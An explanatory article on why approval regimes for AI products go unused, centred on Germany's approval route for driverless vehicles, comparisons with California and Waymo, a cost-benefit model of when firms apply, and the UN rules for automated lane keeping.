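# Why AI certification and approval regimes go unused, and how to design ones that firms adopt

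## What is an approval regime, and when is it unused?

An approval regime is a set of rules under which a body decides whether a product or activity meets stated requirements. Cars, gas boilers and medicines all go through one before they are sold. Governments and standards bodies have begun to build such regimes for artificial intelligence, and some of the new ones are unused or nearly so. A regime may be unused because it is badly designed, because it is new, or because it covers a product that nobody can yet make. The usual measure of use is uptake, the share of eligible firms or products that go through a regime. Where nobody knows how many are eligible, the measure has to be the number of applications and approvals.

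Many of the examples come from automated driving, a use of AI that lawmakers regulated early. Germany passed a law on it in 2017, seven years before the European Union adopted its general AI Act.

### Kinds of scheme

Under type approval, an authority approves a product's design before sale, and the approval covers every unit built to that design. New family cars sold in Germany, for example, need type approval under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). A public authority certifies that the type of vehicle meets the technical requirements. A "technical service", which is a laboratory or assessor that the authority has designated, carries out the tests. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, stating that the car matches the approved type.

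Child seats are sold in the United States without such approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards but approves neither vehicles nor equipment. Under this system, called self-certification, the maker declares that its product complies, and authorities check afterwards. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the maker must use "reasonable care" in making the declaration, and penalties run as high as $27,168 for each violation. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, calls the American system "trust-but verify" and type approval "verify-but-trust", and says many carmakers find the American system harder to satisfy. The council has an interest in saying so because it represents firms that self-certify, but it is right that self-certification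 postpones checking rather than abolishing it.

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows a product meets its requirements. In some cases the maker can do it alone, and in others the law requires an outside body. Anyone who wants to sell a gas boiler in the EU must submit the design to a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated for the purpose. If the maker follows a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard tied to the law, the product is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. No ministry has to sign off on the boiler, which is the main practical difference from the car.

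The Fairtrade mark on coffee is an example of voluntary certification, in which an outside body states in writing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Coffee without the mark is legal, but sellers pay for the mark because some buyers prefer coffee that has it.

The last type is the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision, with guidance and sometimes relief from certain rules. For example, a start-up might test a payment app on a few hundred real customers while the financial regulator monitors the trial. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, traces the idea to British financial technology in 2016. The AI Act adopted the idea, defining a sandbox as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority" where providers can develop and test an AI system for a limited time. Participation is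 voluntary. A firm typically leaves with advice and evidence, but must still meet the ordinary rules before it sells the product.

Real regimes mix these forms. European car approval, for example, includes both outside testing and a declaration by the maker. Uptake depends more on what a firm may do without approval or certification than on what the regime is called. A carmaker cannot sell a car in Europe without type approval, but a roaster can sell the same coffee without the Fairtrade mark, perhaps for a little less.

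### Levels of driving automation

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a competent human could.

At Level 2 the system both steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. At Level 3 the driver may look away while the system is driving, but must take over when asked, usually with a few seconds' notice. At Level 4 the system needs no driver within set limits, such as a particular district. If something goes wrong, it brings the car to a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside.

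The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), systems from Level 3 upwards perform the complete driving task. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains the driver's role this way: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." A Level 2 system may therefore handle city traffic more capably than a Level 3 system that works only in motorway queues, and still leave all the supervision to the driver. Carmakers sometimes sell "Level 2++", which is not an SAE level, and its driver has to watch the road as at Level 2.

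### Four kinds of non-use

People call a scheme "unused" in at least four different situations.

1. **Nobody applies.** Firms have looked at the route, or never heard of it, and stayed away.
2. **Firms apply, but nothing wins approval.** The authority refuses, or the applications sit undecided, or the applicants give up halfway.
3. **Firms win approval and then stop offering the product.** Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained German approval for Level 3 systems, and early in 2026 both announced that they were dropping them.
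4. **Firms use only a preliminary route.** They take out permits to test and go no further. In August 2026, for instance, the Chinese developer Momenta obtained a permit to test Level 4 vehicles throughout Germany, as Huang (2026), in *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany*, reported. Such a permit covers development, not regular service.

The first two situations and the last can look identical from outside, because authorities tend to publish approvals but not applications. A firm that asks an official informally, hears that its case is hopeless and doesn't apply leaves no record. Yet the remedies differ. Faster processing might help where applications pile up, but it does nothing for a carmaker that already holds its approval and finds too few buyers.

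A low count of approvals can also mislead, because it doesn't show how many approved products are in use. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), records two Level 3 approvals. The makers sold the system as an extra for around €6,000, but there is no public figure for how many customers bought it, so the two approvals might cover thousands of cars in use or very few.

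A count of zero applications is weak evidence until one knows how many firms could have applied and for how long. Suppose that each eligible firm has a chance *q* of applying in any given year, and that firms decide independently. With *n* firms and *t* years, the chance of seeing no applications is (1 − *q*)^(*nt*). If *q* is 20 per cent, two eligible firms will produce no applications in one year 64 per cent of the time, so a zero is almost no evidence that firms are staying away. With ten firms and five years, the chance falls to about one in 70,000, and something must be keeping firms away. The assumption of independence is generous, since firms watch one another and a single missing guideline can hold all of them back. A long run of zeros may therefore have a single cause.

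Both numbers are hard to establish. Which firms are eligible depends on who has a working product, and developers guard that information. Even the opening date is debatable. Germany's route for Level 4 vehicles has a statute from 2021, detailed rules from 2022 and official guidance on approving operating areas from February 2024. In April 2026 the research service asked how many vehicles held a Level 4 operating permit, and the KBA, the federal motor transport authority, answered none. By then the route had been open for almost five years if a firm could sensibly apply once the statute was in place, or for little more than two if it needed the 2024 guidance first.

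### When does a firm apply?

A simple rule helps to sort the possible causes. Suppose a firm cares only about expected profit, and that its best alternative remains available if the authority turns it down. If it stays away, it earns the profit from that alternative, *A*. If it applies, it pays the cost of applying, *C*, and bears the cost of delay, *D*, whatever the outcome. With probability *p* it wins approval and earns *B*, the profit from the approved product, less *L*, the added expected liability. With probability 1 − *p* it fails and falls back on *A*. Applying is worthwhile when

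*p*(*B* − *L*) + (1 − *p*)*A* − *C* − *D* > *A*

which simplifies to

***p* × (*B* − *L* − *A*) > *C* + *D***

*B* is the product's revenue minus the ordinary costs of making and selling it. *L* is how much more the firm would pay in legal claims, on average, than it would with its alternative. For example, the maker of a system that lets the driver look away may be liable for crashes that a court would otherwise have blamed on the driver.

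*A*, the term that needs the most care, is the profit from the best option that does not need *this* approval. That option may need a different approval, and the cost of getting it is subtracted from *A*. For a maker of Level 3 systems, the obvious alternative is a good Level 2 system, but in Europe that also needs permission. *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*, a page from the German transport ministry (BMV), covers efforts to get Tesla's driver-assistance system approved across Europe. The alternative can also be the same product sold in another country or sold without a badge. Under a voluntary scheme, *B* − *A* is what the badge adds to profit, which may be very little.

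The chance of approval, *p*, is the firm's own estimate, and vague rules can lower it even when the authority is friendly. If a service needs several permissions, *p* is the chance of getting all of them. *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) explains that a German robotaxi business needs an approved vehicle, an approved operating area, registration for the road and a passenger-transport licence. *C* covers fees, tests, paperwork and the engineers who write the safety case. *D* covers the sales a firm loses while it waits and the money it has tied up in an idle product. NHTSA, the American regulator, uses self-certification, and its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* says this saves the cost and time of the lengthy testing that type approval involves. That claim concerns only *C* and *D*, not the effect on public safety.

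If *B* − *L* − *A* is zero or negative, the firm will not apply even when approval is certain, free and instant, so cutting fees will not change its decision. Once a firm holds an approval, *p* no longer matters and the firm has already spent *C* and *D*. It keeps selling as long as *B* − *L* exceeds *A*, with any cost of keeping the approval valid counted in *B*. A withdrawal after approval is therefore more informative than a failure to apply, because the original application fee and the queue cannot have caused it.

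If the firm would lose its alternative after a refusal, for example because a customer signs with somebody else in the meantime, the test becomes *p*(*B* − *L*) − *A* > *C* + *D*. The firm then needs an extra (1 − *p*)*A* in expected value to pass, so firms with the most to lose hold back first.

The rule leaves out a good deal:

- **Reputation.** A public refusal can hurt a firm's other products, and an approval can lend them some shine.
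- **Rivals.** The first applicant teaches the authority its job at its own expense, and competitors then walk through the open door. This gives everyone a reason to go second. A race for the same city pushes the other way.
- **Learning.** A firm may apply at an expected loss in order to find out what regulators want. Test permits are attractive partly for this reason, since they let a firm improve its guesses about *p* and *B* before it commits serious money.
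- **Political pressure.** A minister who wants a national success can make staying away expensive, or can make an application look safer than it is.

Firms also guess at the six quantities, and two firms with the same product may guess differently. The rule is best used to ask which term a proposed reform would change.

### The product may not be ready

Besides the rules, the main possible reason for an empty scheme is that there is nothing to approve. In the terms above, either no firms are eligible, or *p* is close to zero because the product would fail any honest test. The scheme is then early, and loosening it would only let bad products through.

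For driverless vehicles, this was a plausible explanation in 2022. A member of the European Parliament asked the European Commission why its new rules allowed approval only in small series, at most 1,500 vehicles of a type a year. In a reply quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Commission said that developers worldwide had tested only a few prototypes, under their makers' supervision, and that industry expected low numbers for two or three years. Some of the German evidence still supports this explanation. Volkswagen does not plan to begin series production of its driverless ID. Buzz van until 2027, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). After a successful test drive in Berlin, the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* (2026) put possible use of the technology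 at 2028 or later.

As a general account, it has become less convincing. Kizilirmak counted more than 8,000 robotaxis in commercial use by September 2026, in over 20 cities in countries such as the United States and China. One case comes closer to a controlled comparison because it involves the same company and conversion kit in two countries. *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV* (Kugoth, 2026) reported in November that a Berlin start-up that converts Hyundai cars already runs them without a safety driver in Tallinn, but has only planned pilot projects in Germany.

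That is suggestive but not proof. A car that can drive in Tallinn may not be able to drive in every German town, and a company may start abroad because a customer there signed first. Better evidence would be companies starting to apply after the rules changed or a new product appeared, but not both.

Even then, the two explanations are hard to distinguish, because readiness depends partly on the rules. Developers finish a product for the places where they expect to sell it. If approval in one country looks slow or doubtful, they have reason to develop for another country's roads instead, and a few years later there may be no vehicle ready for the first country's roads.

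## What happened to Germany's approval route for driverless vehicles?

Germany was one of the first countries to regulate driverless vehicles. In 2021 the Bundestag amended the Road Traffic Act to cover Level 4 vehicles, and the amendment is usually called the Autonomous Driving Act. Neither the EU nor the UN had rules for such vehicles at the time, and lawmakers intended the German rules to allow regular driverless service until common European rules arrived. The ordinance containing the detailed rules, the AFGBV, took effect on 1 July 2022. The European Commission adopted its own rules five weeks later, on 5 August.

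The German route stayed open alongside the European one. More than five years after the Act, no vehicle is known to have entered regular service through the German route.

### The steps to regular service

In Germany, a driverless bus or taxi needs approval for the vehicle itself, approval for the area where it will drive, registration, and a person who monitors it remotely.

The maker first applies to the KBA for an operating permit. To qualify, the vehicle must be able to drive itself within a defined area without anyone steering or constantly watching. It must obey traffic law, and its collision-avoidance system must put human life above everything else. If every option would endanger someone, the system may not use personal characteristics to choose between people. When the vehicle reaches the limit of its abilities or loses its radio link, it must stop in the safest place it can find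 and switch on its hazard lights. The maker also submits plans for IT security and data protection, and the Federal Office for Information Security helps the KBA examine the IT side.

The ordinance sets an ambitious safety standard, requiring tests suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver. In 2023 members of parliament from the AfD party asked whether that meant an average driver or a very good one. The federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in writing, in *Autonomes Fahren in Deutschland* (2023), that there is no model driver. The vehicle has to pass each of the scenarios selected under the ordinance, and the government considers the pass marks generally stricter than what one expects of a person.

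To meet one of the pass marks, a vehicle turning into or crossing a road must leave any car that has right of way at least three seconds before the two would collide. The government justified the figure by stopping distance. A car approaching at *v* metres per second is at least 3*v* metres away, and if it brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², it needs *v*²/6 metres to stop. It stops in time if *v*²/6 ≤ 3*v*, which holds up to 18 metres per second, or about 65 km/h. Developers can design to a rule like this, but they can't easily predict how the KBA will judge a complete safety case, because there is no earlier decision to look at.

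The keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle, then applies to an authority of the federal state concerned for approval of an operating area, a specified part of the public road network. The Act does not specify how large the area must be or how precisely it must be drawn. The authority has to find that the vehicles will not disrupt traffic there and will not endanger people considerably more than ordinary local traffic does. The government's first draft was stricter and gave towns a veto. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, changed both points, so the authority must now consult a town but does not need its agreement. In February 2024 the transport ministry published 26 pages of criteria meant to help the states reach uniform decisions, but these are only recommendations.

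The keeper then registers the vehicle and takes on duties that include regular maintenance and a check before departure every day. The vehicle must also have a "technical supervisor", a named person who can switch off the driving function from outside or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, but who does not steer. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for example, the vehicle stops, sends data about the scene and proposes a way round. Once the supervisor approves the manoeuvre, the vehicle checks it again and does not carry it out if it would endanger anybody. Steering from a distance is a different activity, which Germany has allowed under a separate ordinance since 2025. The keeper is liable for accidents regardless of fault, as with any other car.

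Anyone who carries paying passengers also needs a passenger-transport licence. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, cited a view that the keeper's and supervisor's duties under the ordinance probably already satisfy most of the licence's requirements, so it is likely to be a lesser hurdle.

A maker can also seek EU type approval for the vehicle and its driving system, under the Commission's Regulation 2022/1426. The KBA can grant this approval too, and it is valid throughout the EU. The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles that work within a set area or on a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves in prepared car parks. The maker must prove that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its operating area during its lifetime. The European rules don't require separate approval of that area, but German law does,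 even for vehicles with EU approval. EU approval is subject to the small-series limit of 1,500 vehicles a year.

### How many permits, and of what kind?

In August 2023, thirteen months after the ordinance took effect, the German government told parliament that the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) had issued no operating permits because nobody had applied for one. The government said this was unsurprising for a new technology under the world's first regulation of its kind, and it expected applications to rise as vehicles came to market.

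The later figures are less complete. The KBA's figure of zero from 27 April 2026 counts operating permits, and the published answer does not give the number of applications. A manufacturer may have applied by then and still been waiting for a decision.

| What was counted | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for an operating permit | 0 | August 2023 | Bundesregierung |
| Vehicles with a Level 4 operating permit | 0 | 27 April 2026 | Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages |
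| Approved operating areas | no federal figure in either document | – | – |
| Vehicles approved for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions | about 250 | 27 April 2026 | Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages |

The figure of 250 test vehicles is a running total, so it includes any no longer on the road, and a single company can account for dozens of them. It also combines Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. A state could in principle approve an operating area before any vehicle is allowed to use it, which would not bring regular service any closer.

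The best-known approval since April is a test permit, though it could be mistaken for the missing operating permit. On 15 September 2026 the Swedish company Einride announced that a truck with no cab for a driver was making daily deliveries to a Lidl supermarket near Kassel. Einride described the approval as a "first-of-its-kind permit" from the KBA and as "a German Level 4 approval". *Fahrerloser Lkw* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that the KBA had issued a test permit, dated 14 August 2026 and valid until 28 February 2027.

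The permit's conditions are those of a trial. The truck covers about 400 metres between a warehouse and the shop, up to three times a day, at no more than 25 km/h. The KBA requires a car with a driver to follow it, which Lidl and Einride left out of their announcement, as Jendrischik pointed out. The truck runs at night, according to *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw* (Kellerhoff, 2026). The regional press also treated the operation as a trial, as in *Lidl testet in Hessen fahrerlose Lastwagen* (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026). The permit therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table, though it still has some value because it is unusual for Germany to allow a vehicle with no driver's seat on a public road at all.

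Other recent approvals are also for testing. Momenta's nationwide permit covers urban roads and is not tied to particular cities or routes, according to *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*. A shuttle called BumbleB received a testing permit in November, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026). No operating permit has been publicly reported since April for Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD, the driverless van due to enter series production in 2027, or for any other vehicle. However, the KBA's last known count is seven months old, so a permit could have gone unreported.

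### The reasons that firms and researchers give

The research service collected explanations from a 2022 study for the North Rhine-Westphalian mobility network innocam.NRW, a 2024 study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO, and position papers from companies and lobby groups. Most complaints concern how the rules work in practice. Fraunhofer IAO concluded that Germany's basic legal framework was sufficient and that the difficulties lay in the procedures. The VDV, the association of public transport operators, also considered regular driverless service possible under existing law, though details still needed fixing.

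Sixteen federal states decide on operating areas, and companies told Fraunhofer IAO they feared that the states' procedures differed or would diverge. This fear is plausible, but it does not show what happened to any applicant. Differences between states would also matter more for expansion than for a first service, because a company running shuttles in one town deals with only one state.

The VDV's complaint about repeated checks concerns software updates, which had been a problem in its members' pilot projects. It argued that an update that only makes the ride more comfortable should not trigger a new assessment of the whole system. Few people would disagree, but somebody still has to decide which updates don't affect safety, and with driving software that isn't always obvious. The European and German rules may also duplicate checks. After a maker has proved its vehicle safe in a given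 area for EU approval, the keeper will apply to a German state for approval of that same area. It is hard to say how much work this would repeat until somebody has done both.

Staffing matters because much of the commercial appeal of driverless vehicles is that they save on drivers' wages. Companies told Fraunhofer IAO that the law required overqualified people for the daily departure check and for technical supervision. Continental, which supplies parts to carmakers, asked for simpler monitoring duties and argued that large-scale testing and series operation were inconceivable without them. A high salary adds little to the cost per vehicle if one supervisor can look after twenty vehicles, but a pilot project with two vehicles has to spread it over just those two.

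A German permit is of limited use abroad, and a developer may not want to build a vehicle for one country. The innocam.NRW study made this argument mainly about private cars, which carmakers sell internationally. It described the problem as less serious at Level 4, where the likely product is a transport service in a defined area, which might be profitable within Germany alone. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, nevertheless called for common rules across the EU and beyond, including for technical supervision and road traffic law. Continental found it hard to move test vehicles between EU countries and suggested that member states recognise each other's test permits.

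Bitkom, Continental and the VDV all brought up the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year. In 2022 the Commission had presented it as a temporary measure for gathering experience before it developed rules for larger series by July 2024. The limit still applied when the research service finished its paper in May 2026. It probably discourages investment more than it blocks a first launch, since no company needs 1,500 vehicles to start a service in Hamburg. If developing and proving a vehicle cost €150 million, to use an invented figure, that would be €100,000 per vehicle spread over 1,500 vehicles, but €10,000 over 15,000.

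Nearly all of this is industry opinion. The research service warned that the two studies drew heavily on companies' views, so a complaint that appears in both a study and a lobby paper may be one complaint counted twice. These organisations also have interests to defend. Volkswagen wanted rules requiring part of the code for autonomous driving systems to be written in Europe. These would have added regulation and been awkward for its American and Chinese rivals. Yet MOIA, Volkswagen's mobility subsidiary, complained in general terms that Europe concentrated on regulation while the United States and China did better with a leaner approach.

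In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, the KBA's president, Damm (2026), told the Bundestag's transport committee in February that the rules needed further simplification to speed up the approval of both vehicles and operating areas. This deserves more weight than the same remark from an applicant, who has more to gain from a faster procedure.

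The authorities have also had to rehearse the procedure. The KBA, the state of Baden-Württemberg, the carmakers' association VDA, the VDV and the TÜV-Verband, which represents technical inspection companies, worked through a simulated approval of an operating area. A letter from spring 2026, headed *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung*, proposed filling a gap in that exercise with a drive on real roads to find out whether the ordinance was workable. The drive took place in Berlin on 9 June 2026, with a research car from the Technical University of Munich, as AUTO BILD's *So macht ein Robotaxi den Führerschein* reported. The Rhein-Zeitung's *Fahrerlos durch die Staustadt Berlin?* (2026) focused on how far the technology had come, but the drive also showed that, four years after the ordinance took effect, its users were still trying to establish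 how one of its central steps would work.

### California and Waymo

In California, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has gone from testing to a commercial service. In October 2018 it obtained a permit to test without a driver. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across its American cities.

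California's route also has several stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. The Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry passengers for money. A robotaxi company therefore needs several permits from two agencies, much as it would in Germany, so the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation.

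The evidence that companies have to supply is a larger difference. Under the rules that applied to Waymo at the time, the company described the roads and conditions in which its vehicles would drive, tested them by its own methods, and certified to the Department that it was satisfied they were safe. The Department reviewed the application but, unlike Germany, did not prescribe test scenarios. Waymo also did not need federal approval for the driving system. The United States relies on self-certification, and Waymo's converted Jaguars kept their steering wheels and pedals, so they still met the ordinary federal standards for cars.

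Strict enforcement can follow these lighter entry requirements. In October 2023 the Department suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars struck a pedestrian, already hit by another car, and dragged her along the road. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. German lawmakers chose to check for such failures before vehicles carry passengers. The empty register is one drawback of that choice, but California's earlier start exposed people on its roads to failures like Cruise's.

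Germany's timing looks less bad when compared with California's. California had rules for driverless vehicles from April 2018, and Waymo won permission for an unrestricted paid service in San Francisco more than five years later. The KBA's count in April 2026 came less than four years after the German ordinance took effect. But Waymo had to develop the technology during those five years, whereas a company arriving in Germany in 2026 could bring a system that already worked elsewhere.

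Few companies in California move from testing to deployment either. In 2025 around thirty held a permit to test with a safety driver, but only three held a deployment permit, and one of those, Mercedes-Benz, held it for a Level 3 system. At a similar rate, most German test permits would probably not lead to deployment even if the German procedure were excellent.

### Immature technology, a small market or a difficult route?

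If immature technology explains the German figures, companies that do not apply for the operating permit should also be unable to run without a driver in other countries. That fits much of the German industry. In nearly all earlier German Level 4 trials, as Jendrischik noted, a safety driver sat at the wheel, and Volkswagen's van is not yet in series production. The Berlin start-up that already runs cars without a safety driver in Tallinn is an exception. Einride is a partial exception, since it put a truck without a cab on a public road in Tennessee in 2022, four years before it did so in Germany.

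Einride's German trial is ambiguous evidence, though. The truck travels at 25 km/h with an escort, which could mean that the technology is immature or that the KBA, which insisted on the escort, is being cautious.

Market size helps explain why developers with working vehicles would enter larger countries first, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody has completed the process in Germany. The research service found that numerous foreign makers, as well as Daimler Truck's subsidiary Torc Robotics, were testing mainly in Japan, China and selected American cities. But Germany has more than eighty million people and several large cities, which is enough for a taxi service, and innocam.NRW expected Level 4 services to be viable there. Foreign interest has also grown. Momenta had announced plans to test in Munich with Uber before it won its nationwide permit, and Tesla wants to build its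 Cybercab robotaxis near Berlin, according to Autohaus' *Wo steht Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren?*. Building the cars in Germany would not necessarily mean that Tesla could run them there.

If the route is difficult, there should be stalled applications, companies that operate abroad but only test in Germany, and complaints from people who have been through the procedure. Only the second of these is on record. In 2023 suppliers criticised the procedure as too complicated and wanted clear responsibilities and uniform criteria, scenarios and tests. The federal government replied that the rules were appropriate. Since no one had applied, neither side could point to a case. The suppliers might still have been right, because firms do sometimes decide not to apply after looking at the requirements. But the first well-prepared applicant might also get through without much trouble.

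In the previous section's rule, immature technology and the uncertainty of the procedure both lower *p*, the chance of approval. A small market and the 1,500 limit lower *B*, the profit from an approved product. The procedure also raises *C*, the cost of applying, and *D*, the cost of delay. These effects combine, so a company could tolerate any one of them and still be put off by all of them together.

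The immaturity of the technology is enough to explain the zero in 2023. Even Waymo won permission for its full San Francisco service only that August, and hardly any company had a driverless vehicle to submit in Germany. Immaturity is no longer a sufficient explanation in 2026, because working systems exist and some of their developers are interested in Germany. The difficulty of the procedure probably explains a good part of the delay, mainly because developers are unsure how the authorities will apply rules that the authorities themselves have had to rehearse. Germany's small market is a more plausible reason not to build thousands of vehicles than not to launch a first service.

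Volkswagen can provide a better test than any of these comparisons, because it is a German company with a purpose-built vehicle and a strong interest in its home market. In spring 2026 it still aimed to start running robotaxis in Germany that year. If it gets an operating permit soon after series production begins, under much the same rules, immature vehicles will look like the main cause of the long gap. If the vans are ready but still waiting for a permit, the procedure will be much harder to defend.

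### A first stage or a substitute?

Test permits are meant for development, under conditions that the KBA sets. If the system works well, many companies should test, some should fail and a few should apply for regular service. The TÜV-Verband took this view in 2025, arguing that test projects helped developers find technical problems early and helped lawmakers adjust the rules. Its members sell inspections and can expect work from both testing and regular service, but the California figures support the general pattern.

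According to the KBA's figures, no company had turned a Level 4 pilot into regular service by April 2026. Some pilots were research projects that never had that aim. A public project with driverless shuttles in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim ran for 58 months and ended early in 2026 with a final report, and MAN's motorway truck project ended in May 2025. Around fifteen bus and shuttle projects were under way in German cities in spring 2026, mostly run by local transport companies, often together with universities.

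Public money may keep some operators at the testing stage. The federal government supported research on automated and connected driving with about €48 million between the ordinance taking effect and August 2023. A subsidised pilot gives a local bus company publicity, experience and a partner university at little risk, whereas regular service would leave it with the full cost of supervision and no research grant. The Passenger Transport Act also allows authorities to grant temporary exemptions for trials of new kinds of transport, so an operator can run the passenger service as a trial too. Such an operator may have no use for an operating permit, even if it has no complaint about the permit itself.

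Commercial operators are in a different position. Einride's truck does real work under a permit meant for development. It handles all the dry goods deliveries on its route, which Einride expected to exceed 3,000 pallets in four months. To that extent, the test permit has replaced approval. But the arrangement needs a driver in the car behind, a person to load and unload the truck, and a technical supervisor watching remotely. Moving groceries 400 metres this way surely costs more than paying one truck driver. While such conditions apply, a test permit suits companies that want data or publicity, but is a poor substitute for approval for those that want to make money from driving.

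The conditions on a test permit could affect whether companies go on to seek an operating permit. If the KBA relaxed them step by step, dropping the escort and extending the routes, a company could gather the evidence for an operating permit while earning some revenue. But if it relaxed them without limit, companies could run a regular service on a test permit and would have little reason to go through the full assessment. The law reserves test permits for development, but a company that updates its software every few weeks can claim indefinitely that it is still developing its vehicles.

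Einride and Lidl say they want to extend the route to several shops. Their permit expires on 28 February 2027, and they will then have to seek another test permit, apply for a more permanent approval or stop.

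## Why did carmakers get automated lane keeping approved and then withdraw it?

Mercedes-Benz and BMW got further with Level 3 driving in Germany than anyone has with driverless vehicles. They won approval for automated lane keeping (ALKS), which steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways while the driver looks away, but dropped it in early 2026.

The carmakers had met the technical requirements in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). Countries that apply the regulation accept one another's approvals, so a carmaker needs to pass only once. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties, so an approved vehicle should have a far larger market than one with a purely German permit.

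### What the regulation requires

Automated lane keeping may run only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical divider between opposing traffic lanes. In most countries that means motorways. While it is on, the system does all the driving. It must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in, including those on making way for ambulances, and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

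The general standard is what a "competent and careful human driver" could achieve, but for some common dangers the regulation gives a formula. Suppose another car cuts in, travelling *v* metres per second more slowly. The system must avoid hitting it if the time left before impact is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s². At that rate, losing a speed difference of *v* takes *v*²/12 metres, a gap that would otherwise close in *v*/12 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds give the system time to react. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car moves in at 30 km/h, the threshold is about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of just under nine metres. If a car cuts in closer than that, a crash may be unavoidable, and the system must minimise the harm.

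The handover to the driver follows a fixed sequence. Suppose a car travelling at 95 km/h comes upon unexpected roadworks. As soon as the system detects them, it must signal the driver to take over, with a light and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal. At an unchanged speed, the car would have travelled about 264 metres by then. The system switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a halt, usually at no more than 4 m/s². Braking at that rate takes about another 87 metres. A simple system stops the car in its own lane, while a more capable one can move it to the hard shoulder first.

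When the system knows about an event in advance, such as reaching the driver's exit, the signal must come early enough for the car to stop before that point. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once.

Because of this handover, drivers can read their emails but can't go to sleep or climb into the back. The system must watch for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and must have detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver and must start the handover within 15 seconds. It must also start the handover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. A film playing on the car's own screen must stop as soon as the handover begins.

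The car also carries a recorder so investigators can tell whether the person or the system was driving. It logs when the system went on and off, how the driver overrode it, every request to take over and the reason for it, emergency manoeuvres, failures and detected collisions. Timestamps must be accurate to within a second, and the data must survive a serious crash.

To get approval, the maker submits documents and a sample vehicle to a technical service. The service audits the maker's safety analysis, including its coverage of situations that are hard to stage, and then tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The maker must also comply with separate UN regulations on cyber security and software updates. If the maker later modifies the approved type, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to amend the existing approval or require a new one.

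### The speed limit rises from 60 to 130 km/h

The first version of the regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h, so on a motorway the system could be used only in congestion. Germany's delegate had already proposed 130 km/h in September 2020, according to meeting records collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. The higher limit took effect on 4 January 2023, according to the amendment history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

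A system that goes faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it doesn't have to stop in fast traffic. It must detect obstacles from further away too. The regulation assumes braking at 5 m/s², so a car travelling at *v* metres per second needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, and the required sensor range is somewhat longer than that.

| Top speed | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Minimum forward sensor range |
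|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 70 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 130 m | 150 m |

Raising the speed from 60 to 130 km/h therefore requires more than three times the sensor range. The sensors must reach that far reliably for the life of the system, despite wear.

From 2023 onwards, the German cars' speeds were limited by what their makers had built and proved safe, rather than by the UN limit. BMW brought out its 60 km/h system in 2024, more than a year after the UN limit had risen to 130 km/h, and Mercedes received permission for only 95 km/h in December 2024. The old limit may still have had a lasting effect, since both companies did much of their development while 60 km/h was the highest speed they could hope to get approved.

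### Approval to sell and permission to use

The UN regulation covers how the car is built but doesn't change each country's rules on driver behaviour. Where traffic law requires drivers to watch the road at all times, someone who reads emails on the motorway breaks the law even if the car is approved. Market analysts at S&P Global say only a few countries have adapted their laws, and name Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany. The number of parties to the regulation, 57, is therefore a poor guide to the size of the market.

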